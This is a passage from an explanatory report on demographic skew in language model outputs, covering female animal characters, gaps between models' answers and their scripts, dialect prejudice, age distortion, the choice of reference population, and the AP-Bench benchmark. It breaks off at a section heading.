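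The paper's main argument is that neutral language can erase women. It suggests that developers encourage models to avoid gendered language as a safeguard against bias, and that female characters disappear as a result. This explains part of the shortage. In the river stories, the animal was female in 13.4% of people's stories and 2.8% of the models'. People gave the animal a gender 53% of the time, and the models did so 34% of the time. If the models had still given only 34% of animals a gender, but had chosen between male and female in the same proportions as people, 8.7% of their animals would have been female. Neutral language therefore accounts for the fall from 13.4% to 8.7%, and the preference for male animals accounts for the larger fall from 8.7% to 2.8%. GPT-5.1 used neutral language less often than people did and still wrote very few female animals.

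It's also unclear how much of the models' neutral language comes from safeguards. "It" is an ordinary English pronoun for an animal, and people avoided gender in nearly half of their own stories, so only the models' additional neutrality needs explaining.

The results for animals are very different from those for human workers. The version of Gemini 2.5 in *Generating the Modal Worker* made 78% of engineers women, while Gemini 2.5 Flash made 1.7% of animals female. Gadhia and colleagues found a surplus of women in OLMo 3 7B's occupational stories, but the model's animals were male more than three times as often as female. Finkley and colleagues had expected a contrast like this because they thought developers would have tuned their models on stories about doctors and flight attendants but not on stories about talking bears. The contrast fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since training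 text about animals also differs from text about people.

Replacing old books with new ones in the training data may not help much. Finkley and colleagues cite research that found female human characters became more common in children's books over the twentieth century, but female animal characters did not. Even a collection of picture books going back seventy years has a far higher share of female animals than the models' stories, so the age of the text can't be the only cause.

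### What models answer and what they write

In September 2026, researchers at the World Bank and several universities published *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight models' answers with the media the models generated. As a reference, they surveyed 695 adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually performs each of 22 roles: 12 occupations, such as engineer and cook, and 10 household activities, such as grocery shopping and caring for the elderly. Answers ranged from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women).

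People's impressions are a less reliable reference than a labour survey, and the researchers recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements, which tend to reach younger, more urban and better-educated people. The American sample had only 30 people, but their average answers for the 12 occupations correlated at 0.95 with official statistics on women's share of workers. In India, the correlation was only 0.42 overall, but 0.89 for formal occupations such as doctor and secretary. The researchers note that official surveys undercount women's informal work, so a mismatch in informal occupations doesn't show that the respondents were wrong.

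They then asked the models the same questions. Answers from the five models not specialised in a local language correlated with the survey at 0.81 on average. Next, they had the models write scripts and other material for short videos, films, podcasts and images featuring a person of a given nationality in one of the 22 roles. The prompts didn't specify a gender. Another model classified the protagonist as male, female or neither, and stories without a single protagonist counted as neutral.

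When the models generated media instead of answering questions, their average score moved towards men by 0.72 points on the four-point range (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10). For the five general models, the researchers convert the scores to a male share of 44% in the answers and 66% in the media. This conversion assumes, for example, that "most often men" means 75%. Men were overrepresented relative to the survey in 19 of the 22 roles. The largest change was for cooks, from 16% male in the answers to 79% in the media. This result should be treated with some caution because the Yoruba prompt confused "cook" with "police officer", but Yoruba was only one of five languages.

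The size of the shift depended heavily on the language of the prompt. With English prompts about India, Kenya or Nigeria, the shift was small and not statistically significant. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but there was no shift in Hausa. An English-only audit would have missed most of the problem in these countries.

Some of the contrast between languages may come from the wording of the prompts. The published Hindi example calls the doctor *vyakti*, "person", which is grammatically masculine and takes masculine verb forms, so the prompt may have suggested a man. The published Hausa example asks for a video about several doctors, and Kazemi and colleagues scored stories without one main protagonist as neutral, which could hide a shift towards men. Grammar can't explain everything, because the shift also appeared in Yoruba and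 Swahili, which don't have separate words for "he" and "she".

When asked, a language model can answer that most cooks are women, yet make most of the cooks in its scripts men. It evidently learned the answer from its training data, so missing information isn't the main problem.

Modal generation alone can't explain this gap. The researchers used a low temperature, 0.3, which exaggerates whichever majority a model already has. If the model had already favored women as cooks, the low temperature would have made its cooks more uniformly female. Its cooks were mostly men, so its underlying probabilities must have favored men.

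The most likely reason for the different odds is that the two requests draw on different kinds of text. A question about who does a job resembles articles and statistics about work, while a request for a script resembles film and television, where studies cited by Kazemi and colleagues found about three male characters for every female one. The models' output shifts in the same direction as this imbalance, though that doesn't prove that scripts in the training data caused the shift. If they did, adding accurate employment statistics to the training data would do little to change the models' scripts, because the models already give roughly the right answer when asked who does a job.

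## How to tell whether old text is the cause

When a model's stories contain too few members of a group, old training text is only one possible reason. To check for it, researchers can compare the output with population figures for many past years and see which year fits best. They can also train models that differ only in the age of their training text and see whether the output changes. Finally, they can look for skews that match no year, because an accurate but outdated record of the population could not produce them.

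### Which year fits best

If a group's share in a model's output matches its real share in some past year, that is only weak evidence that old text is the cause. Suppose women's share of surgeons has risen by 0.5 points a year to 30%, and women are 12% of the surgeons in a model's stories. The stories match the profession of 36 years ago, but a model trained on up-to-date text that mentioned female surgeons too rarely could produce the same share. If a group's share has been growing for long enough, almost any shortfall will match some past year.

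Testing many occupations together is more informative, because if old text is the cause, the model's output for all of them should match roughly the same past date. If the text is nine years old on average when someone uses the model, the model should show every steadily changing occupation as it was nine years earlier. Women's share should be furthest off in the occupations that changed fastest and correct in those that didn't change. The model should overrepresent women in occupations where their share has fallen. A model that only exaggerates stereotypes wouldn't be expected to produce this pattern. Occupational audits such as *Generating the Modal Worker* compared model output with data from a single recent year, so they can't show whether the pattern exists.

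The best-known comparison with several past years is about stereotypes, not group shares. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model short texts in African American English or Standardized American English and measured which adjectives it associated with the writer. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race, so Hofmann and colleagues call these associations covert. They also measured overt associations, with prompts that named African Americans.

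The comparison used surveys from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012 that recorded which adjectives Americans associated with African Americans. The models' covert associations agreed most with the 1933 survey. Agreement fell with each later survey and was close to chance for 2012. The overt associations showed the opposite trend and agreed most with the 2012 survey, although their agreement with any survey was rarely much above chance.

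This result doesn't show that the models learned their prejudice from text written in the 1930s. Their covert associations were more negative than those in any of the surveys, so no year matches exactly. The 1933 survey was the most hostile of the four, so it would probably be the closest match for any very hostile list of adjectives, even one learned from recent text. GPT-2 also learned mainly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and little of that text can date from before the Second World War.

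The surveys also differed from the model tests in subject, because participants were asked about African Americans and the models about people who wrote in a particular dialect. Prejudice against the dialect persists. Hofmann and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people heard a Black speaker give an alibi and judged the speaker more criminal and less educated when the alibi was in African American English. If researchers surveyed Americans about the dialect today, the answers might match the models' output more closely than the 1933 answers do.

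The match with the 1930s also looks weaker for the newer models in the study. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), lists the five strongest adjectives from each survey and each model. The table shows how many of a model's five covert adjectives are also in a survey's top five.

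| Model | 1933 | 1951 | 1969 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 (each) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-4 shares "ignorant" with the 1933 list, but "loud" and "aggressive" with the 2012 list. Five adjectives are a crude measure, and Hofmann and colleagues based their agreement scores on each model's full ranking. Still, these lists don't fully support the claim that models from 2023 have the stereotypes of 1933. It is safer to conclude that the models were very negative about people who write in African American English.

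That prejudice persists in more recent models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 pairs of texts with the same content in the two varieties of English. All 19 rated the African American English versions less professional, by an average of 77 percentage points, and less likely to come from an educated speaker, by 69 points. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because Törnberg set the temperature to zero where possible, so a small change in a model's odds could flip its answer from yes to no.

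Törnberg did not compare the answers with past surveys, but the age of the text does not easily explain one contrast in the results. All 19 models rated people with typically Black first names as more hireable than people with typically white ones, by an average of 3 points, when the name was the only sign of race in the text. Yet all 19 rated people who wrote in African American English as less hireable, by an average of 31 points. Törnberg suggests that developers' tuning has overcorrected the kind of bias that is easiest to audit and left the bias against dialect in place.

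The contrast between modern overt views and old-fashioned covert ones does not hold for every model, either. *Aligning to What?* (2025) repeated the dialect experiment with other models and compared the favourability of their adjectives with that of the adjectives in the same four surveys. All the models it tested had negative associations with African Americans even when the prompt named the group.

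An older finding about occupations could also be mistaken for evidence of lag. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave four models from early 2023 ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". For "he", their choices correlated more strongly with people's beliefs about who does each job (0.67) than with US labour statistics (0.50). For "she", the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46.

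The belief ratings came from a study published in 2003, but people may have held much the same beliefs in 2023, so the age of the ratings doesn't show that the models were twenty years behind. Kotek and colleagues had also used belief ratings to choose the occupations, which probably favoured beliefs in the comparison. To tell whether the models' picture was old or distorted, they would have needed belief ratings and labour statistics from both periods.

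The finding is now mainly of historical interest. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compared newer models' stories with the same 2003 ratings and with labour statistics for 2023. Women made up over 80% of the characters in 35 of 106 occupations, while men made up over 80% in only 5. Labour statistics from an earlier year would match the stories even less closely, because men dominated more occupations then. But writing a story is a different task from interpreting a pronoun, so the two studies don't show that the models' underlying associations reversed.

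### A skew that matches no recent year

The clearest example of a portrayal that was not true of any recent year concerns age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from five websites, along with nine language models. In both the images and the models, women were associated with youth more than men were. Among celebrities with known birth dates, for example, the women pictured on the film site IMDb were 6.5 years younger on average than the men. But US census data from 2009 onwards showed no clear age difference between working women and men.

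Guilbeault and colleagues tested the language models with 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "intern" and "cook". For each word, they measured whether a model placed it closer to language about women or men, and about young or old people. In GPT-2 Large, the words closer to men were also closer to old age, with a correlation of 0.87. The other eight models showed the same pattern, although the dates of their training data ranged from 2013 to 2023.

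For the simpler models, the words that stood for youth were "child", "teenager" and "adolescent". Women may appear near such words because they more often look after or teach children, so some of this correlation may not come from writers portraying the women themselves as young. A correlation between word associations also can't show how many years younger a model would make a female character.

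An experiment with résumés avoids both problems. In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. Each request gave the applicant one of 32 names, half female and half male, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. For the same occupation, applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT chose the applicant's gender itself, the men were 1.3 years older than the women.

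ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age helped men slightly more than women. The estimates imply that ten extra years of age would raise a man's score by about 0.4 points more than a woman's. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

If the models learned the age gap from accurate but outdated facts about the workforce, working women must once have been younger than working men. The census comparison begins in 2009, so it can't rule out such a gap in earlier decades, when more women may have left paid work after having children. But most web text is more recent, as the audit of C4 found, and the small amount of older text would need an implausibly strong influence to create the whole age gap.

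Old text could still contribute in another way. Suppose films and magazines portrayed women as much younger than men in the 1990s and do so less today. A model trained on reviews and interviews from both periods would then learn a larger age gap than today's media show. The model would lag behind current portrayals, even though the older ones never matched the workforce. Comparing its output with the census can't detect this lag. Detecting it would require a similar measure of media portrayals for each year, or models trained on text from different years.

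Current media may also sustain the distortion, even without old text. In another experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, 459 Americans used Google, some of them to search for images of people in various occupations. Those who chose a picture of a woman estimated a lower average age for that occupation, by 5.5 years, than did those who chose a picture of a man. If such impressions affect what people write, new text will contain the same skew.

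### Comparing predicted lag with observed gaps

Steady social change produces only small gaps, such as the 4.5 points the lag formula gave for surgeons. Even if a group's share changed by one point a year and the text averaged twelve years old when someone used the model, the gap would be only 12 points.

Some of the gaps in *Generating the Modal Worker* are far larger than this. The table shows how much a group's real share would have to change each year for nine-year-old text to explain each gap.

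| Output | Gap (points) | Yearly change required (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Women among Gemini's engineers | +63 | −7.0 |
| Hispanic people among Gemini's housekeepers | +48 | −5.3 |
| Black workers at the median share, four models | −11 | +1.2 |
| Asian workers at the median share, GPT-4 | −3 | +0.3 |

Old text could explain the engineers Gemini describes only if women had made up 78% of American engineers about nine years ago and 15% now. The gap for Black workers looks smaller, but old text could explain it only if their share of a typical occupation had risen from almost nothing to 11% in nine years. Only the shortfall of Asian workers is small enough that old text could plausibly be the main cause, and even that would require rapid growth for such a small group.

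The direction of a gap can rule out old text as the cause even when its size doesn't. Hispanic and Asian people have become a larger part of the American workforce and White people a smaller one, so old text should lead a model to show too few Hispanic and Asian workers and too many White ones. On average across occupations, the audit found too many Hispanic and Asian workers and too few White ones. Likewise, old text can't explain why a model overrepresents women in an occupation where their share has been rising.

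Training text can differ greatly from current facts when a sudden change comes shortly before the cutoff. Old text is therefore a reasonable explanation when a model uses a group's former name or describes a repealed law as current, but a poor one when the model leaves out a group whose numbers have barely changed for decades.

Lag can also combine with modal generation to produce a large gap. Suppose women's share of an occupation has risen by 0.5 points a year and is now 52%. In text that is nine years old on average, it would be 47.5%. A program that always picks the most likely option would make every character in that occupation a man if it relied on the older text, and a woman if it relied on current text. A 4.5-point lag in the text would therefore put women's share of the output 52 points below their actual share.

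Gaps of this kind should occur in occupations split almost evenly between men and women. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found a similar pattern in 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations from four generations of the image model Stable Diffusion. The models underrepresented women by 20 to 46 percentage points on average, and the gaps were largest in nearly balanced occupations. But a model that favours men for any reason would show much the same pattern, because women can be underrepresented by at most 5 points in an occupation that is 5% women.

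Occupations in which women have recently gone from a slight majority to a slight minority would help separate these explanations. Old text combined with modal generation should make nearly all the characters in those occupations women, whereas a general preference for male characters should make them men.

### Changing only the age of the text

The most direct way to isolate the effect of old text is to train several models that differ only in the age of their text, with the same design, amount of text, mix of sources and tuning. Researchers would then give the models identical open prompts and count the characters from each social group in their outputs. Very few studies have come close to this.

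Comparing successive releases of a commercial model is a poor way to test whether old text is the cause, because developers change much else besides the training data. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found that gender skew did not fall steadily across generations of Stable Diffusion, and that SDXL was more skewed than both an earlier and a later model. This shows that a newer release can be worse, but not whether newer training data helped.

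Madhusudan and colleagues' study of bestselling novels comes closer, because they tuned the same models on one decade of novels at a time. Among the chief executives identified as either women or men, women's share rose from 12% after tuning on novels from the 1950s to 34% after tuning on novels from the 2010s, an average rise of less than 4 points per decade. The samples are small, but a rise of this size fits the modest gaps that the lag formula predicts.

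Male authors outnumbered female authors throughout, but by less in recent decades. Some of the rise in female chief executives could therefore come from a change in who wrote the bestsellers rather than from the age of the novels. To separate the two, researchers could compare novels from different decades while keeping the proportion of female authors constant.

Every model in the study had also learned from modern text before it saw the novels. *Time Machine GPT* (Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, 2024) showed that such knowledge is hard to remove. A model trained on text up to 2022, then trained further on text from earlier years, still gave the names of future national leaders a higher probability than models that had never seen later text did. Tuning a modern model on old novels may therefore understate how different a model trained only on old text would be.

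Drinkall and colleagues built models that avoid this problem. They trained one from scratch for each year from 2011 to 2022, using the same design and 2.5 billion tokens each time. The training text was 60% news and 40% Wikipedia. The Wikipedia articles were used as they stood at the end of that year, and the news came from the preceding five years, with more weight on recent articles. The twelve models scored similarly on standard tests, so differences in their output should come mainly from the text.

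Drinkall and colleagues did not measure group shares. Their models have only 117 million parameters and would probably write poor stories, but researchers could compare the probabilities the models give to "he" and "she" after "The surgeon said that". If the probability of "she" rose from year to year as fast as women's share of surgeons but always stayed 15 points below it, the text would be up to date but consistently underrepresent women. If the probability instead matched women's share from several years earlier, old text would be the better explanation.

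*Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data* (2024) tracked social biases over time, both in posts and in models trained on them. In the posts, bias about men was stable, while bias about women fluctuated more. The study measured stereotypes and negative language, not how often each group appears.

Experiments that keep the pretraining text fixed show how much other factors can matter. Tuning OLMo 3 roughly tripled the odds that a character was a woman. Gadhia and colleagues also found that giving a character a university degree in the prompt doubled those odds, which would raise women's share from 50% to 67%. If the share changed steadily by 0.5 points a year, text would have to lag by decades to produce a gap that large.

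Researchers can now test much longer gaps using models trained entirely on historical text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several, with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930. One of them, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1930. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), its developers also released a model with the same design and amount of training that learned from contemporary web text. Researchers could run Hofmann and colleagues' dialect experiment on both. If the modern model's outputs were as hostile to writers of African American English as the historical model's, old text would not be needed to explain the hostility.

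A difference between the two models would be harder to interpret, because the historical model learned only from writing that people published and preserved, while web text includes casual posts by millions of ordinary users. A gap of nearly a century is also too wide to show how nine-year-old text affects the surgeons in a model's stories. Researchers would need a series like the yearly models from Drinkall and colleagues to test that, but with models large enough to write the stories.

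## Which population the output should be compared with

Zheng and colleagues asked six models, 30 times each, to create a character who is a chief executive in the United States. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Whether that is too many depends on what the output is compared with. Women make up 33.0% of current American chief executives and 49.8% of American residents, and an equal split between two genders would make them 50%. An evaluator could also choose not to set a target percentage.

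Women are overrepresented here by all three figures, though by different amounts. If all the chief executives in a model's outputs are women, women's representation ratio is 3.0 relative to real chief executives and 2.0 relative to residents. When outputs are less extreme, the choice of comparison can also change whether a group counts as overrepresented or underrepresented. Women among the thousand surgeons, for example, were underrepresented relative to the population but overrepresented relative to the profession.

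Any of these figures can serve as a reference, but treating one as a target requires an argument that the outputs ought to match it. Zheng and colleagues found that studies of generated text usually skip this argument. Existing definitions of fairness don't supply it either. Nearly all of the thirteen that Zheng and colleagues reviewed concern decisions about real people, such as whether a bank approves loans for men and women at the same rate. When a model invents a chief executive, there is no such decision to assess.

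### Four decisions behind a target

Turning a reference into a target takes four decisions, which Zheng and colleagues call commitments. The table shows their choice for each decision when handling ordinary requests, along with some alternatives.

| Decision | Their answer | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| What the outputs distribute, and for what use | Chances to appear in a role, across many invented characters in present-day settings | Simulated workers, historical fiction |
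| Whose representation counts | Everyone who lives in the place named in the prompt | Current job holders, citizens, the intended audience |
| How to divide the weight | Equally among people | Equally among categories |
| Which source supplies the numbers | Censuses and surveys of residents | Population registers, labour surveys |

The order of the questions matters because good data can't make up for a missing argument at an earlier step. An accurate labour survey shows who holds a job, but it doesn't show that job holders are the people whose representation matters. An evaluator who can't defend an answer to one of the questions should stop there and not set a target.

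Even when the target is well defended, a score measures fairness only if outputs closer to the target are fairer, an assumption that Zheng and colleagues treat as open to dispute. A model could match the target share for every group and still give one group all the demeaning roles.

### Residents or job holders

When a prompt asks for a story about a chief executive in the United States, Zheng and colleagues take the place as naming a society and the job as describing what the character does. On this reading, everyone in that society has a stake in who appears. If a group lives in the country but never appears as a chief executive, the stories portray its members as unsuited to the role, and that needs a justification. This argument rests on a presumption of equality from political philosophy, which holds that only unequal treatment needs to be justified.

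Current chief executives are a much narrower group, and schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination all affect who belongs to it. Labour statistics record the combined result, but they can't show how much of the gap between 33.0% and 49.8% comes from unfair barriers and how much from causes that few people would object to. Theories of justice also differ on where to draw that line. Anyone who adopts 33.0% as the target is aiming to match the existing workforce, perhaps without meaning to. *Generating the Modal Worker* used labour statistics as its reference but calls them a descriptive baseline, not an ideal.

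One could object that accuracy about the workforce is a legitimate aim, and Zheng and colleagues agree for some uses. A researcher simulating a survey of nurses needs the real proportions of social groups among nurses, and a writer setting a story in a 1955 hospital needs the proportions from that year. The disagreement is about ordinary requests with no stated purpose.

There is a reasonable case for accuracy in the stories too. A target based on residents is the same for every job, so about half of the preschool teachers and half of the mechanical engineers in the stories should be women. Women were 97.1% of American preschool and kindergarten teachers and 11.2% of mechanical engineers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. Someone who learned about these jobs only from the stories would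 get both proportions wrong, and might not realise that women face any barrier to becoming engineers. If mixed causes mean that labour statistics can't show a gap is fair, the statistics can't show it is unfair either.

Zheng and colleagues can partly answer this, because a character can portray the work accurately without being typical of the people who do it. A reader who wants to know how many engineers are women can also ask the model directly, and Kazemi and colleagues found that models often answer such questions more accurately than their scripts would suggest. This helps less if readers pick up proportions from fiction without asking.

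Using residents as the comparison population also has weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the words "in the United States" don't imply this choice, and that borders, migration and census practices are also products of history. They leave open whether some uses call for another population, such as citizens, speakers of the prompt's language or the system's users. The target could also be based on people qualified for the role, but that choice would need its own justification. Resident totals also include children, who can't be chief executives. Including them hardly changes the gender target, but it raises the Hispanic share of the ethnic target because younger Americans are more likely to be Hispanic.

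So the argument better supports a claim about who has to justify a target than the claim that residents are the right one. When the two references give different results and nobody has stated a purpose, it seems best to report both. Some findings hold with either reference. The models in the occupational audit made about 0.3% of workers Black in a typical occupation, far below the Black share of the workforce (about 11%) or of residents (about 12%).

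### Reality, stereotype or balance

Designers of search engines faced a similar choice before language models were widely used. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) compared Google's top 100 image results for each of 45 occupations with US labour statistics. The images, from July 2013, slightly exaggerated how male or female an occupation was. They also slightly underrepresented women. If half the people in an occupation were women, women would appear in about 45% of the images.

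Kay and colleagues described three models a designer could follow. Under the stereotype model, the search engine keeps or increases the exaggeration. Under the reality model, it corrects the results to match the workforce, and under the balanced model, it moves them towards equal numbers of men and women.

The stereotype model is commercially attractive. When researchers varied the gender mix in sets of results, participants gave higher ratings to sets that fitted the occupation's stereotype. A company that optimised only for such ratings could produce exaggerated results without intending to.

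Another experiment tested whether the mix of men and women in image results affects what people believe. Participants estimated women's share of various occupations, waited two weeks, looked at a manipulated set of results and then estimated again. Going from a set with only men to a set with only women would raise the second estimate by about 7 percentage points. Participants' first estimates had a much larger effect on the second, and they were already quite accurate, since the real shares explained about 72% of the variation in them. Participants made the second estimate immediately after seeing the images, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts or builds up.

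This is modest evidence that people pick up proportions from what they see, but it doesn't favour one model over the others. If the effect builds up, the reality model would keep people's estimates accurate, while the balanced model would make them less accurate about the present but might weaken the belief that some jobs are for men. Kay and colleagues took no side. In the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a news release about the work, Munson said only that designers should know the consequences and be "making conscious choices around them".

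Pictures can also portray men and women unequally even when the numbers are balanced. Raters thought people in the pictures looked less professional when their gender was unusual for the occupation, and many of the female construction workers were sexualised caricatures. Showing more of these pictures would make the numbers more balanced but might well strengthen the stereotype, so Kay and colleagues suggested combining the balanced model with better pictures of the less common gender.

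### Equal weight per person or per category

"Balance" can mean an equal share for each category or an equal weight for each person, which makes each group's share match its share of residents. The difference is easy to overlook with two gender categories, because women are almost exactly half of residents. The two meanings give very different shares when groups differ in size.

Suppose a country has three groups that make up 90%, 8% and 2% of its residents. The last column shows the weight the category rule gives each member of a group, compared with a weight of 1 under the per-person rule.

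| Share of residents | Target, equal weight per person | Target, equal weight per category | Weight of each member under the category rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 33.3% | 0.37 |
| 8% | 8% | 33.3% | 4.2 |
| 2% | 2% | 33.3% | 16.7 |

Under the category rule, each member of the smallest group has 45 times the weight of a member of the largest. The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same stories. If 60%, 30% and 10% of a model's characters belong to the largest, middle and smallest groups, the smallest group has five times its expected share under the per-person rule, but only 0.3 times its expected share under the category rule.

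The targets under the category rule also depend on how the statistics divide people up. If the census splits the 8% group into two groups of 4%, each of the four categories gets a target of 25%. The combined target for the same people rises from 33.3% to 50%, while under the per-person rule it stays at 8%.

With real census categories too, the target under an equal split depends on the number of categories. In the sources that Zheng and colleagues used, Black people are 4.0% of residents in England and Wales and 4.3% in Canada. The census for England and Wales has five broad ethnic categories and the Canadian classification has thirteen, so an equal split would make the targets for Black characters 20% and 7.7%, respectively.

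One argument for the category rule is that a group with 2% of the characters is easy to miss in a handful of stories, so an evaluator who cares mainly about visibility might want small groups to have more than a proportional share. But an equal split is a crude way to achieve this. A minimum share would be more direct, provided that someone specifies which groups it covers, how high it is and which other groups' shares are reduced to make room for it. Zheng and colleagues argue that there is no target until these details are specified.

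### How much the comparison changes the scores

To see how much these decisions matter in practice, Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called AP-Bench. They tested three American commercial models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and two Chinese models, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K3. Each model produced 8,640 outputs in English, for a total of 51,840. The prompts covered 12 places, six jobs (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner), two formats (a short story or a character sketch) and two kinds of prompt, with 30 outputs per model for each combination.

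One kind of prompt mentioned no demographic traits. The other required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but suggested no answers. Another language model then recorded the traits that the text stated explicitly, without guessing from names. Its labels had a precision of 90.5% and a recall of 94.5% when compared with one researcher's manual check of 432 outputs. Models seldom mentioned any trait except gender unless the prompt required it, so the main results come from the second kind of prompt.

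The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's characters and the target. To calculate it, one mixes the two distributions half and half, takes the Shannon entropy of the mixture and subtracts the average entropy of the two originals. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For example, a model whose American chief executives are all women scores 0.31 against residents and 0.46 against current chief executives.

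When race, religion and sexual orientation were weighted equally, scores for the mismatch between characters and residents ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.61 for Qwen3.7-Max. Chance alone would rarely produce a score above 0.03. On average across combinations of trait, place, job and format, 64% to 72% of a model's characters would have to change category to match the residents.

Sexual orientation had the highest scores, from 0.78 to 0.93. Between 94% and 98% of people in the surveys behind these targets describe themselves as straight, so the scores could be this high only if very few of the models' characters were straight. Ordinary stories are unlikely to have so few straight characters. Telling a model to state a character's orientation may well make an unusual answer more likely.

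A follow-up experiment confirmed that the wording of the prompt matters, though not in a consistent direction. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, 79% of the characters were women when the prompt mentioned no traits, 48% when it asked only for gender and 67% when it asked for all four traits. The language of the prompt also mattered in a preliminary test with a DeepSeek model, where women's share was 68% with English prompts and 43% with matching Chinese ones.

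Zheng and colleagues then kept the outputs the same and replaced each resident-based target with an equal split among categories. The scores for individual combinations moved by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, but the increases and decreases largely cancelled out, so the overall scores fell by only 0.04 to 0.07.

Comparing a model's output with an equal split among groups, rather than with a country's residents, can make the model look much worse or much better. In the two invented cases that follow, lower scores mean a closer match. If all of one model's Egyptian characters are Muslim, it scores 0.02 against residents, 95% of whom are Muslim, but 0.69 against an equal split among seven religious categories. If all of another model's American characters are gay or lesbian, it scores 0.93 against residents but 0.55 against an equal split among four orientations.

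To count how many verdicts change with the target, an evaluator needs a cutoff for what counts as a match. Zheng and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Between 12.8% and 40.0% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model and the cutoff, with the combinations weighted as in the overall score. These cutoffs are arbitrary, but the ranking of the models also changed with the target, and it doesn't need a cutoff. Moving the target a fifth of the way from the residents' actual shares towards equal shares for each category put Llama 4 Maverick ahead of Kimi K3, and Qwen3.7-Max ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.

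Comparing the output with job holders instead of residents also had a larger effect than the average showed. For American stories whose prompts mentioned no traits, the switch raised the average gender score by 0.03 to 0.06, while the scores for single jobs moved by an average of about 0.14 to 0.17. The average moved less because increases for some jobs partly cancelled out decreases for others. For example, if a model makes every nurse and every engineer a woman, its output is much closer to the actual workforce than to the resident population for nurses, but further from it for engineers.

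### References go out of date too

A census also describes the past. AP-Bench takes its American racial targets from the 2020 census and its targets for sexual orientation from surveys dated between 2019 and 2025. If a group's share of the population rises by 0.5 points a year, a six-year-old census understates it by 3 points. Compared with that census, a model whose training text is also six years out of date would seem to match the population, while a model that reflected the current population would seem to overrepresent the group.

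Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined a million profiles of invented South Korean adults that the chipmaker NVIDIA released in April 2026. A statistical model had assigned their ages and other traits, and a language model had written their descriptions. Song and Hong grouped the profiles by sex, age group and province, and calculated what percentage would have to change category to match official figures.

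The invented adults differed from the April 2026 population register by 1.8%, but from the January 2025 register by only 0.75%. The register itself changed by 1.6% in those 15 months, mainly because the country is ageing quickly. People aged 70 and over made up 15.2% of both the invented adults and the adults on the January 2025 register, but 16.3% of the adults on the April 2026 register. The data therefore underrepresented older people when it was released, although it would have been almost exactly right a year earlier.

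The result also depended on who was counted in the population. For 2024, the difference was 0.6% relative to Korean nationals living in the country, 0.8% relative to the register and 1.4% relative to all residents. The register includes Koreans who live abroad and leaves out foreigners who live in Korea. The choice between the register and the official table of all residents therefore determines whether nearly two million foreign adults are counted.

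Differences of one or two points matter for data that is already close to the population, but they can't explain results like those of AP-Bench, where most of the characters would have to change category to match the population.

Labour statistics have more serious gaps. The American averages for 2025 leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that they are not strictly comparable with those for other years. Its occupational table gives no percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, including actors and mathematicians. For occupations just above that size, the percentages can be too imprecise to use. The table lists 0.0% of the country's 70,000 property appraisers and assessors as Asian, probably because the survey reached almost none of them. Compared with that figure, even one Asian property appraiser in a model's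 stories would count as overrepresentation.

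## What newer and more representative data can fix

Suppose a developer wants the surgeons in a model's stories to match the profession, where 30% are now women. The training text is nine years old on average, which lowers women's share to 25.5%. Writers, crawlers and filters also leave out female surgeons more often than male ones, which roughly halves the odds that a surgeon in the text is a woman and lowers the share to about 15%. Replacing the old text with new text from the same kinds of writers would raise the share to only 18%. Adding the missing women to the old text would raise it to 25.5%, so in this example correcting the omission helps much more than updating the text.

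### Retraining from scratch

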